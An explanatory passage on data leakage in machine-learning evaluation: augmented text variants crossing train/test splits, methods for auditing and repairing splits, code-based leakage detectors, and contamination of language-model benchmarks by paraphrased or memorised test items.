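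A more serious weakness is that changing one word can change five runs. The complaint "The delivery came late and the box had a hole in it" has eight runs of five words. Replacing "box" with "carton" changes five of them, so the two versions share three runs out of 13, a similarity of 0.23. In a 100-word post, two changed words that are far apart leave a similarity of 0.81, and three lower it to 0.73. At a threshold of 0.8, this check will miss most edited variants of short texts and many variants of longer ones.

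### Inferring the parents

For the second check, Boulila and colleagues compared texts by TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts, with more weight on words that are rare in the collection. For each variant, they found the original post in the same class with the highest cosine similarity and treated it as the parent. Replacing or deleting a few words changes these counts very little. The median similarity between a variant and its inferred parent was above 0.98 in every class, and only nine variants fell below 0.5.

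Once they knew the groups, they could count the lineage-linked test records, which numbered 13,164, or 50.2% of the test set. Of these, 11,219 were variants and 1,945 were originals with variants in training. The table compares the two checks.

| | Lineage-linked | Not linked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for shared wording | 7,576 | 46 | 7,622 |
| Passed | 5,588 | 13,018 | 18,606 |
| **Total** | **13,164** | **13,064** | **26,228** |

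Almost every record the wording check flagged was linked, but the check found only 58% of the linked records. If Boulila and colleagues had deleted only the flagged records, 30.0% of the remaining test set would still have had a relative in training. These variants had only word-level edits, so the check would probably miss a larger share of paraphrases and translations.

The shares by class fit the linkage formula given earlier. Here the training share is 0.8.

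| Class | Mean group size | Linked, by formula | Linked, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Depression | 3.7 | 98.7% | 94.7% |
| Anxiety | 7.7 | Over 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Schizophrenia | 70.0 | 100% | 100% |

The observed shares for depression and anxiety are slightly lower, as expected when group sizes vary. In the anxiety class, only 20 of the 4,000 test records were unlinked. The suicidal ideation class had no variants, so none of its records were linked.

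Because of this agreement, a developer who knows only how many originals and variants a dataset has can estimate the linked share before comparing any texts. If an audit then finds far fewer links than the formula predicts, it has probably missed some.

### Repairing the split

Boulila and colleagues went back to the 149,195 originals instead of filtering the random split, and split them 70/15/15, balanced by class. They added every variant of a training post to the training set and discarded the 33,759 variants whose originals were in the validation or test set. The new training set has 104,436 originals and 79,322 variants, while the test set has 22,380 originals and no variants.

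They then repeated the wording check on the new split. It flagged 83 test records (0.4%), mostly reposts and texts written from a template. The rate was similar in the first audit, where 46 of the 13,064 unlinked records (0.4%) shared wording with a training record. The remaining near-duplicates therefore seem to come from ordinary reposting on Reddit.

In a third check, Boulila and colleagues looked for posts with similar meaning. They used a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector, and flagged test posts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 to an original training post. This flagged 174 posts (0.8%), 94 of which had passed the wording check. Many of the closest matches began with the same long passage and then diverged. After they removed every post that either check flagged, their selected model, an ensemble that averages the predictions of three language models,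 had a macro-F1 of 0.844.

However, the semantic check would not reliably find paraphrases. In the experiments on Reddit comments described at the start, variants had an average similarity to their sources of about 0.87 after back-translation and 0.70 after paraphrasing by GPT-4. Similarities from different encoders aren't directly comparable, but a threshold of 0.90 could easily miss most such variants. Lowering it to 0.70 wouldn't work either, because the median test post has a similarity of 0.74 to its closest training post. The check would then flag more than half of the test set, mostly because many people write about the same problems.

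The repair also showed how little data there was for schizophrenia. The random split had 3,500 test records in this class, but the whole corpus has only 500 original posts about it, and the repaired test set has 75. Boulila and colleagues chose a 70/15/15 split because 80/10/10 would have left 50. The F1 of single models on these 75 posts ranges from 0.62 to 0.77, with a margin of error of about 0.08. The same posts account for 71% of the selected ensemble's lead in macro-F1 over the single model that did best on the validation set.

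### What the audit leaves open

The audit measures how many records were linked, but not how much the links raised the score. All result tables cover the repaired split. In the discussion, Boulila and colleagues write that F1 for schizophrenia is "close to 1" when variants are on both sides of the split, but they report no experiment to support this.

Even if that explanation is right, leakage would explain only part of the drop. Schizophrenia makes up 13% of the random test set and 0.3% of the repaired one. On the repaired set, the selected ensemble detects 80% of the schizophrenia posts and mislabels about 0.1% of the others as schizophrenia, for an F1 of 0.76. With the same two rates, its F1 on the random test set would be 0.89. The change in class mix could therefore account for about half of the difference between 0.76 and a score close to 1.

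The inferred parents are also uncertain. If two originals are nearly identical, the method may match a variant to the wrong one, and the similarity scores can't reveal the mistake. Boulila and colleagues argue that the low rate of shared wording after the repair limits how often this could matter. A developer could measure the error rate by making new variants of known posts with the same kinds of edits and counting how often the method finds the right parent.

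The method also relied on the file showing which records were variants, and on the variants keeping most of their parents' words. Matching paraphrases or translations would require a multilingual encoder instead of TF-IDF, and the encoder would have the threshold problem described above.

Finally, the merged file doesn't list the posts' authors, threads or dates. So two posts by the same person about the same episode can be on opposite sides of the repaired split, and nobody can check how often this happens.

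### Comparing linked and unlinked test records

A model may score much higher on linked test records than on unlinked ones because of leakage, but also because the two groups can differ in difficulty, as the earlier study of purchase records showed. In the Reddit corpus they also differ in class. Of the 13,064 unlinked records, 12,728 (97%) are about suicidal ideation and none are about schizophrenia, so comparing overall scores would mostly compare one class with the other three. Scores have to be compared within each class, and of the other three, only depression has enough unlinked records (316) for this to be useful.

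A small difference is also hard to interpret. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports on classifiers tested on generated product names, 34.1% of which also occurred in training. F1 on the unseen items was at most about 0.01 lower than on the full test set. The best model scored 0.997 overall and 0.996 on unseen items, so it had almost no room to gain from repeats. The unseen items also came from the same generator and shared much of its vocabulary, so this result is weak evidence about real product names.

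In *Maya a1* (2026), accuracy on test items with low similarity to the training data equals overall accuracy. But only 0.1% of items on average had a similarity of 0.5 or more. If the low-similarity group is every item below 0.5, it contains nearly the whole test set, so the two accuracies could hardly differ.

Scoring the same test records with two models, one trained with related records and one without, is more informative. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) describes this design for several kinds of records. One training set includes other rows from the same units as the test rows, and the other replaces them with the same number of rows per class from different units. In one comparison on intensive-care data, AUC was 0.834 with the overlap and 0.781 without. Because the test rows are identical, differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. For augmented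 text, the developer would train one model with variants of the test texts and another with the same number of variants of other texts.

The measured overlap also depends on what is counted. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) audited datasets for judging image captions and found that one training set contained 68.4% of the samples in another dataset's test set. The overlap was 32% when each image-caption pair was counted once, because some pairs had many ratings and each rating counted as a sample.

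### Adding leakage on purpose

A developer can also test for leakage without searching for related records, by copying some test records into the training set and seeing how much the test score rises. The copies should raise the score a lot if the split is clean, but only a little if the training set already contains close variants of the test records.

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024) developed this idea on images from car cameras in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*. They first split the Cirrus dataset by driving sequence, so that neighbouring frames stayed together. At each step, they then replaced some of the training images with copies of another 10% of the test images, keeping the training set the same size. They repeated every step ten times. F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.57 with 10% of the test images leaked and to 0.64 with 20%, then more slowly to 0.79 with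 all of them.

From this they derived a rule that the original split probably leaks if the score rises by 5% or less of its previous value at either of the first two steps. They applied it to Kitti, a popular driving dataset, which they had split without regard to sequences. F1 rose only from 0.839 to 0.842 and then to 0.850, so by this rule the split probably leaks. A separate check supported this result. It found 851 pairs of training and test images in Kitti with identical perceptual hashes (fingerprints of how an image looks), and none in Cirrus.

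The 5% threshold does not carry over to other tasks. Suppose a model labels 95% of test records correctly after a clean split. Copying 10% of the test set into training can correct only the errors in that 10%, so accuracy rises by at most about half a percentage point unless the copies also help with other records. The rule would always indicate leakage, even though the split is clean. It would also indicate leakage in the wine dataset described earlier, where copied test rows barely raised an almost perfect score.

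How much leakage raises a score also depends on the model. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model for code to detect security flaws, using three datasets. Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 rose almost in proportion as more was leaked. A model that can't fit individual records well, such as naive Bayes, would gain much less from leakage.

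Babu and colleagues tested their rule on one model and one further dataset, so its error rate is unknown. Comparing the rise with the room for improvement would be a better test. On Cirrus, the first step raised F1 by 0.08, while correcting every error in the leaked images alone would have raised it by roughly 0.05. On Kitti, the rise was 0.003 out of a possible 0.016. A low ratio is a reason to search for related records, but it doesn't prove that there are any.

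### Searching the code

If the code that prepared the data is available, it may show whether the data were augmented before the split. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that checks for this without running the code. It traces how data move through a notebook and marks functions that create new rows from old ones, such as SMOTE's `fit_resample`. If both the training and the test data come from the output of such a function, the program reports overlap between them.

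Yang and colleagues tested the program on 100 random notebooks from GitHub, which they also checked by hand. It could analyse 94 of them. It reported 41 problems, of which 40 were real (a precision of 97.6%), and missed 19 of the 59 real ones (a recall of 67.8%). These figures cover three kinds of leakage, and only eight notebooks had overlap leakage. The program reported overlap in 6.5% of 107,603 GitHub notebooks, including cases where someone trained on the test data by mistake.

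The program tracks data only within a single notebook. If one script paraphrases the texts and saves them, and another loads the file and splits it, the program will find no leak in the second script. The program also needs information about what each function does, so it may miss a custom function that sends texts to a language model for paraphrasing. A report of no leakage is therefore weaker evidence when the data was augmented by paraphrasing than when it was augmented with SMOTE.

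*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns this analysis into a code editor extension but does not retest its accuracy. The extension also offers automatic repairs, but the one for overlap seems unsuited to augmentation. It makes the model train on the training part of the latest split. If the text was augmented before that split, the model was already training on that part, so the repair leaves variants on both sides.

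Machine-learning detectors also miss leaks. Alturayeif and Hassine (2025), in *Data leakage detection in machine learning code*, fine-tuned a language model on labelled pieces of code and reached a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.70. A GPT model with three examples of each class in its prompt reached a precision of 0.19 and a recall of 0.52. Both models processed one block of code at a time, so they couldn't connect augmentation in one block with a split in another.

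More recent language models find more of the errors but still raise many false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an experiment in which such models caught planted flaws in statistical scripts almost every time, but also flagged 17% to 50% of correct scripts. If 37% of studies resample before splitting, as estimated earlier for SMOTE and similar methods, those error rates would mean that only 54% to 78% of flagged studies have the fault. A person should therefore check each flag against the code.

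### Published scores when the data can't be re-split

When the data are private, the parent texts are unknown or retraining would cost too much, readers have to rely on what the researchers published.

When the training and test sets are available, a reader can estimate what share of each class's test items have a variant in training, without retraining anything. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) does this for a benchmark of scanned documents. In total, 35.2% of the test set has a duplicate or near-duplicate in training, but the share is 82% for specifications and 2% for file folders. High accuracy on specifications is therefore much weaker evidence of generalization than the same accuracy on file folders. Using the validation set instead wouldn't help, because 35.4% of it overlaps with training.

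**The code is available.** A reader can run it on source texts with randomly assigned labels, letting each variant inherit its source's label. After a clean split, the model should do no better than chance. The preterm-birth study described earlier ran a similar test on random numbers. Such a test can prove that a procedure leaks, but it doesn't measure how much the leak inflates scores on real labels. The reader can estimate that on similar data by running the code twice, once with augmentation before the split and once with it after, and changing nothing else. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* criticises earlier audits for not separating the effect of step order from that of the resampling method.

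**Only the paper is available.** The reported accuracy $A$ and the linked share $q$, estimated from the number of variants, give a lower limit for accuracy on the unlinked records. The limit assumes that the model labelled every linked record correctly:

$$A_{\text{new}} \geq \frac{A-q}{1-q}$$

| Linked share | Lowest possible accuracy on unlinked records if the paper reports 94% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
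| 80% (one variant per text, 80/20 split) | 70% |
| 96% (two variants per text) | 0% |

With two or more variants per text, a model with a reported accuracy of 94% could still get every new text wrong. This is very unlikely, but the score alone can't rule it out. There is also no standard amount to subtract, because measured inflation varies widely. A reader should treat the model's performance on new texts as unknown and leave the score out of rankings and averages.

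Many papers don't say when the augmentation happened. In their review of security research, Evertz and colleagues labeled such cases "unclear from text" rather than "likely present" or "not present". Two people judged each paper independently, then compared their answers. Language models can help find suspicious papers. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), several models agreed that a study of gesture recognition had not shown that its system works for new people. The paper recommends using the models' answers to support human review, not as proof. Because it tested them on a single study already known to be flawed, it doesn't measure how often they wrongly flag sound studies.

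If the model is available, the best remedy is to score it on newly collected texts. These need the same checks as any other test set. When Boulila and colleagues tested their models on an independent Reddit dataset, they first had to remove 83 of its 1,891 posts (4.4%) for nearly matching posts in the main corpus. A lower score on new texts doesn't prove leakage. DataEval's documentation page *Data Leakage* cites a project that rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks by following the original instructions, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points because the new images differed from the old ones in subtle ways. The score on new texts is still the relevant one for deciding whether to use the model, whatever caused the drop.

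## Does a clean split still protect the score of a pretrained language model?

A clean split keeps variants of the test texts out of the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't affect what the model learned earlier. Most text classifiers now start from a pretrained language model, whose training data may include the test texts or rewritten versions of them. This is usually called contamination.

The risk is greatest with published datasets, because the labels are often online too. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public code repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used one model to probe three others (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for knowledge of the tasks. Each reproduced the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so from the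 task's identifier alone.

Multilingual test sets have the same problem. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) collects earlier checks of ten models. Those checks flagged XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, as contaminated in seven models, and PAWS-X, a paraphrase test, in nine.

### Rewritten test items

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how much a model can gain from training on paraphrases of a test. They had a language model reword the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on the reworded questions. Its accuracy on the original questions rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. Training on Chinese translations instead raised it to 80.9%. On GSM-8K, a set of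 school mathematics problems, training on paraphrases raised accuracy from 28.7% to 95.3%. These figures show possible gains rather than typical ones, since the MMLU models went through the rewritten test 16 times.

A search for shared ten-word sequences detected none of the paraphrased or translated questions in a sample from MMLU. Yang and colleagues did better with a two-step method that retrieves the most similar training items and then asks GPT-4 whether any of them is a rewording of the test item.

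With this method they found that CodeAlpaca, a training set written by an OpenAI model, contains rewordings of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a coding test. A developer who asks a language model for new training examples may therefore get public test problems back without putting them in the prompt. Some of these matches may be coincidences, however, such as a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, which is a very common exercise.

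### Searching an open training set

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check it. The developers of Olmo 3 do publish theirs, and Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched about 260 GB of it for semantic duplicates of test problems:

1. They took a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the data from later training stages.
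2. They turned every text and test problem into a vector and computed the cosine similarities.
3. For each problem and each of the five training datasets, they took 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of texts.
4. A language model judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and a stronger model rechecked those it accepted.

Researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of beginner programming exercises, and for 75.9% of the competition problems in CodeForces.

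They call these figures lower bounds, because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates in a hand-checked sample. But false matches can inflate the share of problems with at least one duplicate. If the judges wrongly accepted one candidate in 100, about 63% of problems with 100 candidates each would get at least one false match. That error rate can't explain the MBPP result, since about 40% of the candidates were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain because the search found only a few duplicates per problem.

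Their definition of a duplicate is also broad, since a training item counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. One MBPP exercise is to check whether two lists share an element, and its match is to list all the shared elements. When Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 of the pairs by type, only about 30% were restatements, paraphrases or translations, including translations into another programming language. Most of the others paired two differently stated problems that use the same algorithm, or a problem with a more general version of it. Many of these probably have no common source, so even a perfect record of lineage would not link them.

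### What standard filters miss

AI companies usually filter their training data by looking for wording shared with test items. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the pairs they had confirmed. The table shows the share of pairs each filter would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (shared run of 50 characters) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3 (shared run of 13 words) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
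| Olmo 3 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8% | Under 0.1% |
| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

MinHash, combined with a search for shared runs of 13 words, removed less than 0.1% of either set. This is a somewhat unfair test of the filters, because the Olmo team had already filtered the data and may have removed the pairs that are easiest to detect. A filter based on wording also cannot match two differently worded problems that need the same algorithm.

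Some developers now also search by meaning. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a check of fine-tuning data that compares vectors, but it doesn't count related examples as contamination if they were written independently. Under that rule, many of the pairs from Olmo 3 might not count.

### Training on half a benchmark

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with worked answers written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the fine-tuned model on the original problems from both halves and on a control benchmark meant to require similar skills.

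They used only the murder mysteries from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as long stories. Each mystery has two suspects. ZebraLogic contains logic grid puzzles. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed after fine-tuning.

| Benchmark (accuracy before) | Trained on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (66.0%) | Exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
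| | Rewritten mysteries | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic (36.9%) | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| | Paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| | Shuffled, substituted and paraphrased | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 |
| MBPP (46.4%) | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| | Rewritten problems and solutions | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

The clearest result is on MuSR, where the model improved just as much on mysteries with no duplicate in the training data as on those with duplicates, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. One program generates all the mysteries from logic trees, and the model probably learned how to solve that kind of puzzle. It also learned from the teacher model that wrote its training answers. After training on exact copies, accuracy was 87.1% when Opus wrote the answers and 82.5% when GPT-4.1 mini did.

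The other benchmarks give weaker evidence. Rewritten puzzles didn't raise scores on ZebraLogic and sometimes lowered them. Many of ZebraLogic's "unseen" puzzles weren't new to Olmo 3, because its original training data contained exact copies of about half the benchmark. On MBPP, each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 7-point gain on unseen problems could be partly chance.

A second experiment used fewer duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given test problem. They matched this rate by mixing four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR mysteries into 10,000 ordinary training examples. The table shows accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes over the data.

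| Model | No duplicates | Rewritten mysteries | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The rewritten mysteries raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points in all three models. For Olmo, about half of the gap arose because the accuracy of the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth pass.

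The "realistic" rate comes from MBPP's beginner programming exercises, which are common online, but the search found nothing like MuSR in Olmo's later training data or in the pretraining sample. Matching that rate for 125 mysteries at once also made MuSR 5% of the training set. The experiment therefore shows what could happen to a benchmark whose problems are as common as MBPP's.

### Is the improvement shallow?

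Spiesberger and colleagues call these gains "shallow generalization", meaning that they extend to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The first half of this claim has good support from MuSR. The second half depends on the control benchmarks, which are weak:

- **TrueDetective**, the control for MuSR, was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing gives about 24%. A model could improve at solving mysteries without its score there changing.
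- **ARC-Challenge**, the control for ZebraLogic, tests science questions, not logic puzzles.
- **HumanEval**, the control for MBPP, is the best match, and there the score rose by 11.7 points after training on rewritten problems. This looks like a broader improvement in programming.

Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge these problems and describe the flat scores as only weak evidence against transfer. They also fine-tuned on the non-duplicate training texts most similar to the test problems. This barely helped on MuSR or MBPP, so they conclude that similarity of topic can't explain the gains. The MuSR result is weak support for that conclusion, because even the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4.

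Whether or not the gains are shallow, keeping lineage groups apart doesn't remove every benefit of training on the same benchmark. That is fine if the score is only meant to measure performance on new texts of the same kind, but showing a more general ability requires a test on held-out domains.

This problem also arises when people compare pretrained models, since one may have trained on more problems like those in the test. In practice, this may seldom change the models' ranking. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks, first with the original questions and then with paraphrased ones. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. But the models are from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 era, and paraphrased questions don't reveal a model that has trained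 on paraphrases. With newly generated questions, the correlation was 0.972.

### Texts written after the model's release

The safest test texts are newer than the model, because it can't have trained on text that didn't exist yet. The release date of the exact model version is a safer date to use than the training cutoff its developer announces. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that the announced cutoff usually describes the pretraining data, and later stages of training may include newer material.

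Several studies have found lower scores on newer material. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions that had resolved before their cutoff than on later ones. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports a 14.4% advantage for Gemini 2.5 Pro on older competition problems. But the pattern was mixed or reversed for some competitions, which suggests that differences in difficulty also matter. Only 29 problems were new enough for all three models tested.

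A model may be contaminated even if it scores equally well on old and new material. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model write questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their training cutoff. But when the questions were sentences from the abstracts with words blanked out, three other models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on the newer papers. Rewriting the material with a model had apparently hidden or removed the effect of exposure.

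New texts can also repeat old ones, so *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that a recent publication date alone doesn't establish a clean test set.

### Private test sets

Keeping a test set private prevents its labels from reaching the web, but a model's score can still be inflated in other ways. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private medical test written from published case reports, which the model may have trained on. New questions that follow a familiar template can also be easier than they look. If the model can search the web during the test, it may find the answers.

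We have little direct evidence of how much keeping a test set private improves the accuracy of its scores. The benchmark in *GIM* (2026) has public and private parts, and 47 model configurations received almost identical ratings on the two, with a correlation of about 0.97. None of the models seemed to have gained much from the public part being available. This is reassuring for that benchmark, but a public test can still leak into training data later.

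A test set with less contamination can still be flawed. After giving up SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks come from public and private repositories and which showed fewer signs of contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, for example because the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. The labels of a private test set should therefore be checked as carefully as those of a public one.

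### New originals instead of reworded tests

Rewording an old test set takes less work than writing a new one, but it protects only against memorisation of the original wording. Xiao and Cheng analysed models that other researchers had deliberately trained on leaked test questions. Models trained on the original questions scored 18.7 points higher on them than on paraphrases, after a correction for difficulty. For models trained on leaked paraphrases, the same comparison did not reveal the leak, but comparing their scores on the paraphrases and on newly generated questions showed a gap of 33.4 points.

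This supports using new items, but not necessarily human-written ones, since the new questions in that comparison were synthetic. The case for human authors is more indirect. A language model may reproduce public test problems when asked for new ones, as the CodeAlpaca matches suggest, and its writing may differ in style from that of real users. Yang and colleagues proposed new exams that evaluators use only once, similar to programming competitions.

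### Naming the model that wrote the variants

Developers who train on generated variants should report which model wrote them. Readers can then check whether that model had access to the test set, which a search of the variants may not reveal, although reporting the model doesn't lower an inflated score.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, fine-tuned "teacher" models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, including the test questions. They then trained "student" models on the teachers' answers to unrelated prompts. The students' average accuracy on the test rose from 26.3% to 31.1%, or to 29.4% when the teachers produced only sequences of numbers.

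The result for numbers is weak. For the one student model with a proper control, the benchmark-trained teacher gave an advantage of 1.5 points over an ordinary teacher, or three of the 198 questions. With ordinary text, the advantage was 5 points, or ten questions. The effect was larger on ARC-Challenge, at 8 to 9 points for both text and numbers, but that teacher had trained only on the official training questions, so it passed on skill at the task rather than leaked answers.

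A useful report gives the generating model's exact version, the date, the prompts and any real examples in them. It should also include what is known about the pretrained classifier's exposure to the test set. For most models, nobody outside the company that developed them can find this out, and the reporting form that Angulo and colleagues propose accepts "unknown" as an answer.
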